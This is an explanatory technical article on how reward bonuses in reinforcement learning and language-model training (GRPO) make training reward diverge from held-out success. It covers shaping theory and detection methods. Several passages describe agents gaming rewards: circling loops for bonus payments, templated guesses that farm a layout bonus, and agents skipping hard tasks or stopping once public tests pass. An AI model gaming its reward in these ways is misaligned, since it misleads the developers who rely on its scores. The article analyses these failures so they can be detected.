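# Why training reward and held-out success can diverge when a bonus is added to the reward, and how to detect the gap

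## What is being compared when training reward is set beside held-out success?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a maze, a video game or a conversation, and receives numbers called rewards. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network. When the agent is a language model, the policy is the model itself and the actions are pieces of text. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as one game or one answer to a maths question.

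Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Later rewards often count for less, with a reward k steps from now multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.99^15 = 0.86 if the agent earns it after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore favours speed even if the designers didn't intend it to. They can remove the discount by setting γ to 1 when episodes have a definite end, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did in *T1* when they trained a language model on long tasks at a Linux command line.

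An agent trains on one set of tasks, but its designer usually cares about others. Murphy gives the example of a video game that generates a new level for every episode, so an agent that has only memorised a few levels will fail. To test whether the learning carries over, researchers set some tasks aside and never train on them. Held-out success is the share of those tasks that the agent actually solves, and training success is the share of training tasks that it actually solves.

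Training reward is the average total reward per episode on the training tasks, including every bonus, in whatever units the designer chose. Engineers watch it because the algorithm has to compute the reward anyway, while measuring held-out success takes separate test runs.

### Why designers add bonuses

The simplest reward is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent may almost never solve the task, a problem called sparse reward. Language models have this problem too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that when a program can check the answer, the reward is often less noisy than human ratings, but positive signals may be rare.

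Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured how much this matters in DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Agents that received only the reward for reaching the goal succeeded in 2.3% of their last 100 training episodes, after 3,000 episodes of practice. Agents with hand-made bonuses for the steps along the way succeeded in 100%. (Both figures are averages over ten runs, and both describe training episodes, not held-out ones.)

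Models learn little from failed attempts because of how training scores them. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for language models, the model answers the same question several times. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers above the average more likely. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Yang and colleagues report that this is what usually happens on tasks as hard as theirs. A batch of attempts took hundreds of hours of computing on isolated test machines, and a pass-or-fail reward provided only one bit of information per attempt. Their pass-or-fail run peaked at 47.2% held-out success, against 59.9% and 64.0% for two runs that gave partial credit. The runs also differed in their training tasks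 and starting model, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to partial credit.

An agent trained on a sparse reward sometimes learns the wrong behavior. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) includes a path-finding game with a penalty for falling. Without a bonus for exploring, the agent learned to stop falling, but it stayed in the safe region until the 128-step time limit and never reached the goal.

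The usual remedy is a bonus, which here means any term the designer adds to the reward for success. Novelty bonuses reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. In random network distillation, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested, a second network learns to predict the outputs of a fixed random network. The bonus is the size of its prediction error, which is large in situations the agent has seldom met. Progress bonuses reward milestones, such as 0.2 for picking up the key. The partial credit in *T1* is a progress bonus. Each task came with a list of automatic tests, and the model received one twentieth of a point for each test it passed.

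Process bonuses reward the way the agent works. Some designers train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution as well as the final answer. Others write the criteria themselves. For example, the search agent in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, had extra reward terms for grounding, cost and redundancy. Format bonuses reward layout. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its model for placing its reasoning between designated tags, and gave this the same weight as a correct answer.

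Other bonuses depend on length or speed. *When2Think* (2026) adds a bonus for efficient reasoning, but only when the answer is correct. Designers can also express this preference as a penalty, or negative bonus. One method covered in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, deducts reward when an answer is cut off for being too long.

Most of these are shaping terms, bonuses meant to speed up learning, but a designer may also want the rewarded property for its own sake. DeepSeek's model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so the company added a bonus equal to the proportion of words in the target language. In the company's own test on a smaller model, the bonus slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the result easier to read. A small drop in success alongside a rising reward may therefore be a tradeoff the designer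 knowingly accepted.

### One formula for the reward

All of this fits one line:

R = c + βb

Here R is the total reward for an episode. The success check is the program or judge that decides during training whether an episode counts as solved, and c is its verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The bonus earned over the whole episode is b, and the coefficient β sets how much the bonus counts relative to success.

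*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) has about the simplest real case. A correct and tidy answer to a maths question gets a reward of 1.1, a correct but untidy one 1.0, a wrong but tidy one 0.1, and a wrong and untidy one 0. The bonus b is 1 for a tidy answer, and its weight β is 0.1. A model that is always tidy and always wrong therefore has a training reward of 0.1 and a success rate of zero. With equal weights, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, the same model would receive half of the maximum reward if both parts run from 0 to 1.

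The choice of β can decide whether a bonus helps. In a pilot study with a small vision-language model, *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) varied β from 0 to 0.5 for a bonus that rewarded using auxiliary clues in geometry problems. A moderate β helped, but performance fell once β passed 0.2. There is no reason to expect the same limit elsewhere, since the scale of b differs from project to project. Wang and colleagues tested random network distillation on an easier version of the key-and-door task and got 100% success with β = 0.01 but about 15% with β = 0.1.

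Bonuses that the agent can collect repeatedly need particular care, because small amounts add up. In the same study, one reward function written by a language model gave 0.02 for every step forward and 1 for a success, so fifty steps earned as much as one success. The agent walked in circles, earned a high reward and reached the goal about 5% of the time.

The verdict c can differ from actual success, because a checker can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. For code, passing all the public tests is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, so c may count broken programs as solved. For mathematics, rule-based checkers can reject correct solutions, and they tend to do so on the problems that *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) examines, whose answers have a complicated written form.

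### Splitting the gap into three parts

Suppose somebody subtracts held-out success from training reward. What is in the difference? Write mean(c) and mean(b) for averages over the training episodes, T for true training success and H for held-out success. Averaging the formula for R gives

training reward = mean(c) + β · mean(b)

Now subtract H from both sides, and add and subtract T on the right:

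training reward − H = β · mean(b) + [mean(c) − T] + [T − H]

The difference between training reward and held-out success is the sum of a bonus term, a check error and a generalisation gap. The bonus term is the bonus the agent received in training. The check error is how much the success check overstates true success on the training tasks. The generalisation gap is how much better the agent does on the training tasks than on new ones.

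This is arithmetic, so it holds for any training run, provided that all the quantities describe the same version of the policy, a success is worth exactly 1, and the rewards are undiscounted (otherwise Murphy's 15-step success would count as 0.86). The reward in *T1* doesn't meet the second condition. The median task there had four tests, so a complete solution to it earned 4/20 = 0.2, and subtracting a success rate from an average of such rewards gives nothing meaningful. With several bonuses, the bonus term is the sum of each mean bonus times its coefficient.

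The bonus term is easier to measure than the check error. It can be read directly from the training logs if the engineers recorded b separately, whereas measuring the check error requires a second, more accurate judgement of the same episodes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task with an exact verifier and ran it alongside seven deliberately degraded ones. Corrupting one stage of the check at a rate of 5% produced an average reward gap of 0.051, while a verifier that checked only outcomes was off by 0.629. Few real tasks have an exact verifier for this kind of comparison.

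Measuring the generalisation gap requires held-out tasks, and the measured value always depends partly on chance. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) analyses the gap formally for language models and divides it further. Part of the error arises because the training questions are a finite sample of all the questions that might come up, and part because the model's answers vary between attempts and researchers can sample only a limited number of them.

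Any of the three terms can be negative, so they can cancel one another. If a strict checker wrongly marks 5% of training episodes as failures, and the agent's success rate is 5 percentage points lower on new tasks, those two terms cancel and the difference equals the bonus term.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe one training run with β = 0.5.

| | Start | End | Change |
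|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bonus | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.60 |
| Mean verdict of the success check | 0.50 | 0.57 | +0.07 |
| True training success | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Held-out success | 0.48 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Training reward | 0.60 | 0.97 | +0.37 |
| Training reward minus held-out success | 0.12 | 0.55 | +0.43 |
| of which bonus term | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| of which check error | 0.00 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
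| of which generalisation gap | 0.02 | 0.13 | +0.11 |

An engineer who watches only the reward sees it rise by more than 60%. Of the 0.37 points gained, 0.30 come from the bonus and 0.02 from errors in the success check. The remaining 0.05 come from real improvement on the training tasks, but the agent has become worse on new tasks.

### Levels and trends

At the start of that run, the reward was already 0.12 above held-out success, and nothing was wrong. A difference in level is expected when a bonus is added, and it can even be permanent without affecting learning. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves this for GRPO when a reward term has settled at a constant value. Adding the same constant to every answer in a group raises the group's average by that constant and leaves the spread unchanged, so each answer's score relative to the group is the same as it would be without the term. Format bonuses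 quickly become nearly constant. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* cites one project in which the format reward reached its maximum within roughly 60 training steps. From then on, the bonus raises the reward curve by about β times that maximum, and this increase is unrelated to what the model is still learning.

The size of a check error is also an uncertain guide. Two of the degraded verifiers in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* had average gaps of 0.090 and 0.156, yet they scored the worse of two texts higher almost equally often, in 13.2% and 14.3% of comparisons. Training depends more on such comparisons than on the average score.

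The difference can also widen in a run that is going well. In a second invented run, the starting values and the rise in the bonus are the same, but the check's verdict and true training success both reach 0.70, and held-out success reaches 0.68. The reward ends at 1.10, which is 0.42 above held-out success. That difference is more than three times the initial one, but the agent solves 20 percentage points more of the new tasks than at the start.

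The two runs differ in what held-out success did while the reward climbed. The warning sign is that the two curves move apart, with reward going up and held-out success staying flat or going down. DeepSeek published a plot of this kind: the reward rose during training as the model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, declined. (The culprit there was a learned model of helpfulness, which the company used as a reward, and not an added bonus.)

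Held-out success can also rise while training reward stays flat. In *T1*, the training reward stayed at about 0.34 to 0.36 from step 50 to the end of the run at step 110. Held-out success was between 55% and 57% up to step 60, then reached 64.0% at step 110. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model was changing which tests it passed rather than passing more of them. The gain is about six tasks out of 89 above the earlier range, twice the variation of roughly three tasks they saw when they re-tested a single version of the model. Stopping the run when the reward levelled off would have lost this improvement.

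The split into three parts shows where the difference between training reward and held-out success lies, but not what caused it. A bonus can also lower held-out success by changing what the agent learns, and that loss is counted under generalisation rather than under the bonus term. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained language-model agents to gain administrator rights on Linux test machines, under four versions of the reward. Late in training, held-out success fell under all four while training success stayed high, so some of the generalisation gap would have opened without a speed bonus. Adding a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds lowered final held-out success by a further 8 points, from 83% to 75% with one base reward and from 87% to 79% with another. Each figure rests on 100 test runs, so 8 points is a rough estimate, though seeing the same drop twice is some reassurance.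 The researchers suggest that the bonus encouraged agents to try familiar exploits before looking for evidence that these would work.

A bonus could increase the check error in a similar way. For example, a coding agent with a speed bonus might learn to stop as soon as the public tests pass and leave the untested cases broken.

In the worked example, the bonus term accounts for 0.30 of the 0.43 increase in the difference, but this does not show whether the bonus caused the agent's 6-point drop on new tasks. If a second run with β = 0 also ended at 0.42, the bonus only made the reward curve look better. If that run ended at 0.52, the bonus lowered success on new tasks, and that loss would be spread across entries in the table other than the bonus term.

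## When does a bonus change which behaviour is best?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the result: the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On a circle with a 20-metre radius, the bicycle gets up to 40 metres closer to the goal during one half of each lap and loses the same distance during the other half. The agent collected the reward for approaching and paid nothing for retreating. (Retellings vary. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, have the bicycle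 making small circles near the goal.)

The learning algorithm worked properly here. Circling increased the agent's reward, so the agent learned to circle. Researchers call this reward misspecification, meaning that the highest-scoring behaviour is not the one the designer wants. Forbes and colleagues mention another case, in which a football-playing robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

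An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward. Whether a bonus changes which policies are optimal depends only on the reward and the environment, so a designer can sometimes work it out on paper before training.

### A loop in numbers

Suppose an agent has just stepped onto a checkpoint that pays 0.1. It can step off and on again, collecting another 0.1 every two steps for ever, or it can walk on to a goal worth 1, which takes three steps and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.95. Counting from the step onto the checkpoint, the two plans are worth

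circling: 0.1 × (1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.95²) = 1.026

finishing: 0.1 + 0.95³ = 0.957

The best policy is therefore to circle for ever, which gives a success rate of zero. Circling a few times and then finishing is no better. The agent faces the same choice with the same payoffs each time it returns, so if one more lap is worthwhile, every later lap is too.

| Payment per visit | Value of circling | Value of finishing | Best policy |
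|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.513 | 0.907 | finish |
| 0.0926 | 0.950 | 0.950 | tie |
| 0.10 | 1.026 | 0.957 | circle |
| 0.20 | 2.051 | 1.057 | circle |

The two plans have the same discounted return when the bonus equals γ(1 − γ²), which is about 0.093 here. Raising the bonus from just below this value to just above it drops the best policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. With γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.02, because a higher discount factor gives more weight to the long series of later bonuses.

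A time limit doesn't remove the problem. With no discounting and a limit of 100 steps after the first payment, circling the same loop until time runs out earns 50 more payments, which is better than going straight to the goal if each payment exceeds 0.02. If the agent can observe how many steps remain and each payment is below 0.5, it earns even more by circling for 96 steps and then walking to the goal, so it succeeds almost as late as it can.

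### Bonuses that cancel out

The bicycle agent could profit from a lap because retreating was free. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form, and proved that bonuses with that form are safe. The designer attaches a score Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

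F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Ng and his co-authors proved that adding F to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the environment's rules. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, they re-established a result that goes back to work by Porteus in 1975.

The term "potential" comes from physics. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare it to potential energy, which changes by an amount that depends only on where a path starts and ends. A hiker who gains a point for each metre of ascent and loses one for each metre of descent gains no points overall by walking in a circle.

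The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted sum of its bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). All that remains is

γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

After N steps the remainder is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as N grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount from a given start, so a policy that was best before the bonus is still best after it. Klassen points out that the guarantee also extends to near-optimal policies. For example, a policy with a return 0.05 below the best stays 0.05 below it.

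Suppose the checkpoint in the loop has a potential of 0.105 and every other place has a potential of 0. Stepping onto the checkpoint adds 0.95 × 0.105 ≈ 0.1 to the reward, as before, but stepping off now subtracts 0.105. This penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.95 × 0.105 ≈ 0.1 and exactly cancels the bonus. Circling forever is worth 0 and finishing is worth 0.857, as they would be without a bonus.

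The γ in the formula is easy to forget. If the designer omits it and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, the agent gains a little reward from each visit to the checkpoint, because the penalty for leaving is discounted more than the bonus for arriving. In this example, omitting γ makes circling the best policy only if the checkpoint's potential exceeds about 1.85, nearly twice the value of the goal. Wang and colleagues note that the reward functions their language models wrote don't enforce this correction, so they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

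A bonus that cancels out can still help because it changes when the agent receives feedback. Suppose the potential of each state equals the highest value the agent can still obtain from there, which is 1 at one step from the goal, 0.95 at two steps and 0.9025 at three. Every step along the shortest path then earns a total of 0, including the bonus. A step back from two steps away to three earns 0.95 × 0.9025 − 0.95 ≈ −0.093, so the agent learns of its mistake before it reaches the goal.

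An estimate of those values may be good enough, which helps because a designer who knew them exactly would hardly need to train an agent. Klassen describes a grid world that Ng and his co-authors used, in which moves went the intended way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to roughly estimate the steps still needed, and used the negative of that number as the potential. Forbes and colleagues report that potentials of this kind sped up learning in a grid world where the agent had to visit a series of places in order. They also cite Wiewiora's 2003 proof that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the learner well-chosen starting values.

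### Is this the only safe form?

Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse for designers who don't know the environment's rules in advance. If a bonus is not potential-based, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy. Many such bonuses are still harmless in a particular environment. For example, a bonus of 0.05 for each visit to the checkpoint is not potential-based, yet finishing remains the best policy in the example above. But if the goal is 20 steps away instead of 3, the same bonus makes circling worth 0.513, compared with 0.408 for finishing.

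The original proof assumed that the environment might allow a move from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues weakened this assumption so that the designer may already know some moves are impossible, such as jumping diagonally across a grid. Potential-based shaping is still the only kind of bonus that is safe in every environment consistent with that knowledge, provided that whenever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

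For a designer who knows the environment, writing the bonus as a difference of potentials is sufficient but not necessary to preserve the optimal policies. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that every non-trivial environment has other bonuses that also preserve them. A bonus may favour some actions over others, as long as it never makes a worse action rank above the best one.

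### When the episode ends

The proof dropped the term γᴺΦ(s_N) because it vanishes in an endless episode. Most training episodes end, however, and the agent's actions affect which state they end in, so the term can change which behaviour is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows this with a choice between two final states. The left state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the right state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, so the agent should go right. With the bonus, and starting from a state with a potential of 0, going left earns 1,000γ and going right earns 100 + 10γ. Going left earns more whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.95, the totals are 950 for left and 109.5 for right.

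His earlier proposal, to give no bonus on the last step, fails because the states just before the end can have potentials that are just as unequal. He instead sets the potential to 0 in whatever state the episode stops, which cancels the bonus the agent has accumulated on the way. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that only pass through it.

The rule also applies to time limits, where almost any state can be the last. For example, suppose an agent in an undiscounted task is close to the goal, at a potential of 0.9. An attempt to finish succeeds 80% of the time and earns a reward of 1, and either outcome ends the episode at a potential of 0. If the potential stays at 0.9 when time runs out, waiting is worth 0.9 and trying is worth 0.8, apart from the starting term that both share, so the best policy is to stand still. Setting the potential to 0 at the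 time limit reduces the value of waiting to 0, which makes trying the better choice again.

### Bonuses that depend on the past

Novelty bonuses don't fit the theorem in its original form, where the potential is a fixed score for each state. The same step earns a different bonus later in training because states that were new have become familiar. In random network distillation, the bonus also depends on a second network that is still learning.

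Other researchers had already extended the theorem to potentials that change with time. Forbes and colleagues went further in 2024 and allowed the potential to depend on anything, including the agent's entire training history. Their result requires a condition on how episodes end. At each step, the expected difference between the final potential, discounted back to that step, and the current potential must not depend on the action the agent is about to take. Grześ's rule sets the final potential to zero, so the condition holds if the current potential doesn't depend on that action.

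They used this result to convert existing bonuses into a safe form. In the simplest version, the agent receives its novelty bonuses as usual, then loses the whole accumulated amount, adjusted for discounting, on the last step. The conversion assumes that the bonus for a step doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards. Most "empowerment" bonuses, which reward an agent for keeping its options open, don't meet this assumption. In two small test environments, the method kept agents from settling on worse policies and sometimes sped up training.

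Such conversions are easy to get wrong. Forbes and colleagues report that a 2015 method was presented as a way to convert any ordinary reward into potential-based form. Seven years later, a team that included the method's lead author proved that it preserves the best choice only for the first action of an episode, so later actions may no longer be the best ones under the original reward.

A safe conversion can also make the bonus useless. In 2025, Forbes and colleagues tested several methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which agents rarely score at all without a bonus for exploring. The methods included the conversion described above, a variant that subtracts each bonus after a delay, and one that gradually removes the bonus during training. All preserve the optimal policies, but none outperformed an agent trained with plain random network distillation. The size of the deduction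 may be part of the reason. Cancelling a bonus of 0.1 after 20 steps takes a deduction of 0.28 at γ = 0.95, while cancelling it after 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99 takes a deduction of more than 2,300.

### A limit on what a small bonus can cost

Many bonuses, such as those for format, are not potential-based. For these, limiting the total bonus per episode gives some protection against changing which behaviour is best.

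Take the reward R = c + βb, with no discounting, and suppose that b always lies between 0 and 1. Write S for a policy's success rate on the training tasks, as judged by the success check, and B for its average bonus. Let M be the policy with the highest success rate and A the policy with the highest combined reward. Since A has the highest combined reward,

S(A) + β·B(A) ≥ S(M) + β·B(M)

Rearranging gives

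S(M) − S(A) ≤ β·[B(A) − B(M)] ≤ β

The policy that maximises the combined reward has a success rate at most β below the highest achievable, where β is the weight on the bonus. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* uses a tidiness bonus of 0.1, so the loss is at most 10 percentage points. *DeepSeek-R1* weights the bonus and success equally, so the limit is 100 points, which is too loose to rule out any loss, although a model can usually be both tidy and correct.

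The middle part of the inequality, β times the extra bonus that A earns over M, is often a more useful bound on the loss than β itself. If the most successful policy would already earn an average bonus of 0.95, only 0.05 is left to gain, so with a weight of 0.1 the loss is at most half a percentage point. A designer can estimate how much bonus is left to gain by training once without the bonus and measuring how much of it the agent would have earned.

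One-time milestone bonuses also have a limited total. Wang and colleagues observe that these bonuses can't be collected repeatedly but can still change which route is best. Suppose a key is worth 0.2 and the agent doesn't need it to reach the goal. Going straight to the goal succeeds 95% of the time, while fetching the key first lowers that to 80%. With the bonus, the detour earns 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00, against 0.95 for the direct route. The best policy is now the detour, which lowers success by 15 percentage points, within the 20-point limit set by the bonus.

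If the agent can tell the tasks apart and adapt to each one, the limit applies to every task separately. This protects easy tasks better than hard ones. An agent that is certain to solve a task has no reason to give up a full point for a bonus of 0.1. But a speed bonus might pay 0.1 for stopping at once, solved or not, and nothing for a full-length attempt. On a task that the agent can solve only 8% of the time, a full-length attempt earns an average of 0.08 and stopping at once earns 0.1, so the best policy is to skip the hardest tasks.

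### Bonuses that grow with every step

The argument fails when the bonus accumulates. If the agent can earn up to 1 at each of N steps, the total ranges from 0 to N and the limit on lost success becomes βN. With β = 0.02, that limit reaches 1 at 50 steps, so it no longer rules out any loss of success. With unlimited steps and no discounting, the argument gives no limit on the loss. Discounting caps the total at β/(1 − γ), but with γ = 0.99 that is still 100 times the maximum bonus for a single step. The same arithmetic applies to process rewards summed over the steps of a language model's reasoning.

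Wang and colleagues warn that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. A reward that isn't summed over steps can also favour continuing, if it scores one more step higher than a conclusion. In *I2C-GRPO*, Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to investigate alerts about attacks that flood a network service with traffic. At each step, the model either asks a question about the evidence or gives its verdict. Running a whole investigation for every candidate action would have taken a lot of computation, so they scored each action by itself. Other language models had drawn up a ranked checklist of useful findings for each situation, and the reward was the weighted share of the checklist that the action and its reasoning covered.

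Zloof and colleagues illustrate their reward with a checklist of four findings weighted 16, 9, 4 and 1. An action that covers the first and third earns 20/30, or 0.67, while one that covers all four earns 1, however many irrelevant findings it also mentions. They acknowledge that a model can raise its expected reward by asserting more findings. They also state that the reward does not penalise additional questions and that training never directly optimises when to stop. Whenever another question would cover more of the checklist than a verdict would, the question earns more reward, even if the evidence is already sufficient.

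The trained model still did well on a separate dataset, raising false alarms on 4.9% of harmless cases, compared with 16.4% for GPT-5-mini, a commercial baseline model. So the incentive did not prevent accurate verdicts. The size of the incentive's effect on the model is hard to judge because the researchers did not monitor the number of findings or the length of the reasoning during training.

### Limits of both guarantees

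The guarantee from potential-based shaping and the limit of β both apply to the policy with the highest reward, which training may never reach. If training stops at a policy whose combined reward is 0.05 below the best possible, the loss of success can be as large as β + 0.05, and in practice nobody knows the best possible reward. Potential-based shaping doesn't change how far a policy's reward is below the best, but that gap can still be large when the computing budget runs out, and a badly chosen potential can slow learning.

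The ranking of policies holds even among those that a limited neural network can represent, but all of these may be poor, and training with a bonus may settle on a different one than training without it. Standard engineering can also break the theorem's assumptions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that the classical guarantee is for fixed potentials, while in current systems the bonus and the learner both change during training. The paper treats the guarantee as conditional in systems that rescale rewards or reuse stored experience. For example, a stored step may carry a bonus computed from a potential that has since changed.

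Neither guarantee covers new tasks. Policies that are equally good on the training tasks can differ on others. For example, one policy may look for the door, while another relies on memorised door locations. Potential-based shaping leaves both optimal on the training tasks, but it can change which one the agent learns.

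## How can training raise the bonus while success stalls or falls?

A learning algorithm doesn't compare every possible policy and choose the best one. It starts from one policy, tries some episodes, and makes the behaviour that earned more reward a little more likely. With the reward R = c + βb, a change to the policy raises the average reward whenever

ΔS + β·ΔB > 0

Here ΔS is the change in the success rate on the training tasks, as measured by the success check, and ΔB is the change in the average bonus. The inequality can hold even when ΔS is negative. With β = 0.1, a change that raises the average bonus by 0.3 increases the average training reward if it lowers the success rate by less than 3 percentage points.

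Proxy optimisation means raising a measurable stand-in for the goal in ways that don't advance the goal. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy exploits a flaw in the reward. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score on the stand-in goes along with real quality early in training. Training then moves the model towards unfamiliar outputs, where superficial features dominate the score.

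### A run in which success rises and then falls

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model answers maths questions and receives a bonus for a clear layout, with β = 0.6. It has three habits:

| Habit | Success rate | Average bonus | Total reward | Share at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 5% | 0.1 | 0.11 | 70% |
| Worked solution | 30% | 0.5 | 0.60 | 29% |
| Guess inside a neat template | 5% | 1.0 | 0.65 | 1% |

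In each round, training multiplies each habit's share by e raised to the power of that habit's reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Round | Share of templates | Success | Mean bonus | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 12% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 4% | 25% | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 9% | 28% | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 67 | 50% | 18% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 84% | 9% | 0.92 | 0.64 |
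| 150 | 98% | 5% | 0.99 | 0.65 |

At the start, most answers with a good layout are worked solutions, so bonus and success are positively correlated. Rewarding layout replaces guesses with worked solutions, and success more than doubles. By round 67, the plain guesses are gone and half of the answers are templates. Templates earn a higher bonus than worked solutions but succeed less often, so the correlation is now negative. After round 20, the reward rises by less than 0.05, while success drops from 28% to 5%.

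Training favors the template here because it has the highest total reward. Success can also stall when solving the task would earn the most, because the agent finds the bonus first. Suppose a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts and writes a tidy answer, which earns the bonus, once in 10. If it makes eight attempts at each question, fewer than 1% of the groups of eight contain a correct answer, but 57% contain a tidy one. Training can then reinforce tidiness in about 70 times as many groups as it can reinforce success.

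### What GRPO does with a small bonus

A designer might expect a small β to keep the bonus in the background. In GRPO, this fails whenever every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose four wrong answers to a question have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, because only the last one is tidy. GRPO goes through these steps:

1. It averages the rewards, which gives 0.025.
2. It subtracts the average from each reward, leaving −0.025 three times and 0.075 once.
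3. It computes the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.0433.
4. It divides by this number. The untidy answers get −0.58 each and the tidy one gets 1.73.

The results are the answers' advantages, which set how strongly training raises or lowers each answer's probability. If the bonus is any positive number x instead of 0.1, the average is x/4, the last answer is 3x/4 above it, and the standard deviation is √3·x/4. Dividing 3x/4 by the standard deviation cancels x and gives √3, or about 1.73. A bonus of 0.001 therefore produces the same advantage as a bonus of 0.1, or as a reward of 1 for a correct answer when the other three answers earn nothing.

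Some programs compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of the group size G. The tidy answer's advantage is then 1.5, again for any x. (Programs often add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation breaks down for bonuses of about that size.)

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the general result for a method that trains a model on its own majority answer, with no answer key. The bonus is too small to raise a minority answer's reward above a majority answer's. But when all the answers in a group agree, the weight of the bonus cancels and the advantages are full-sized, even if the shared answer is wrong. The same happens when every answer in a group is correct. *CONCUR* (2026) gives an example with eight correct answers, one with a slightly lower bonus than the other seven. That answer's advantage is −2.47, however small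 the difference in bonus.

One correct answer in the group is enough to make β matter again:

| Rewards in the group | Advantage of the last answer | The same without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.075 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.001 | 1.73 | 0.00075 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0.1 | −0.42 | −0.175 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the tidy wrong answer scores below the group's average, so training still makes it less likely, but by less than it would without the bonus.

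If the model solves a question with probability p, all G answers in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. At p = 5%, every answer fails in 66% of groups of eight and 44% of groups of sixteen. These groups would have no effect on the model under a pure success reward, but once there is a bonus, they train the model on the bonus alone.

Their influence can exceed that of groups with a correct answer. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for rewards of 0 and 1, the size of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. With one correct answer in eight, this factor is 0.33. If all eight answers are wrong and four are tidy, the advantages are the same as for four correct and four wrong answers, so the factor is 0.5. (The full size of an update also depends on how much the two kinds of answer differ.)

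Dividing by the standard deviation can even lower the average reward. Suppose a model can't tell questions apart and chooses between a full attempt and a short answer, which earns a bonus of 0.1 for brevity. The short answer always fails. The full attempt always fails on 60% of questions and always succeeds on the other 40%. Always making a full attempt would earn an average of 0.4, and always answering briefly would earn 0.1.

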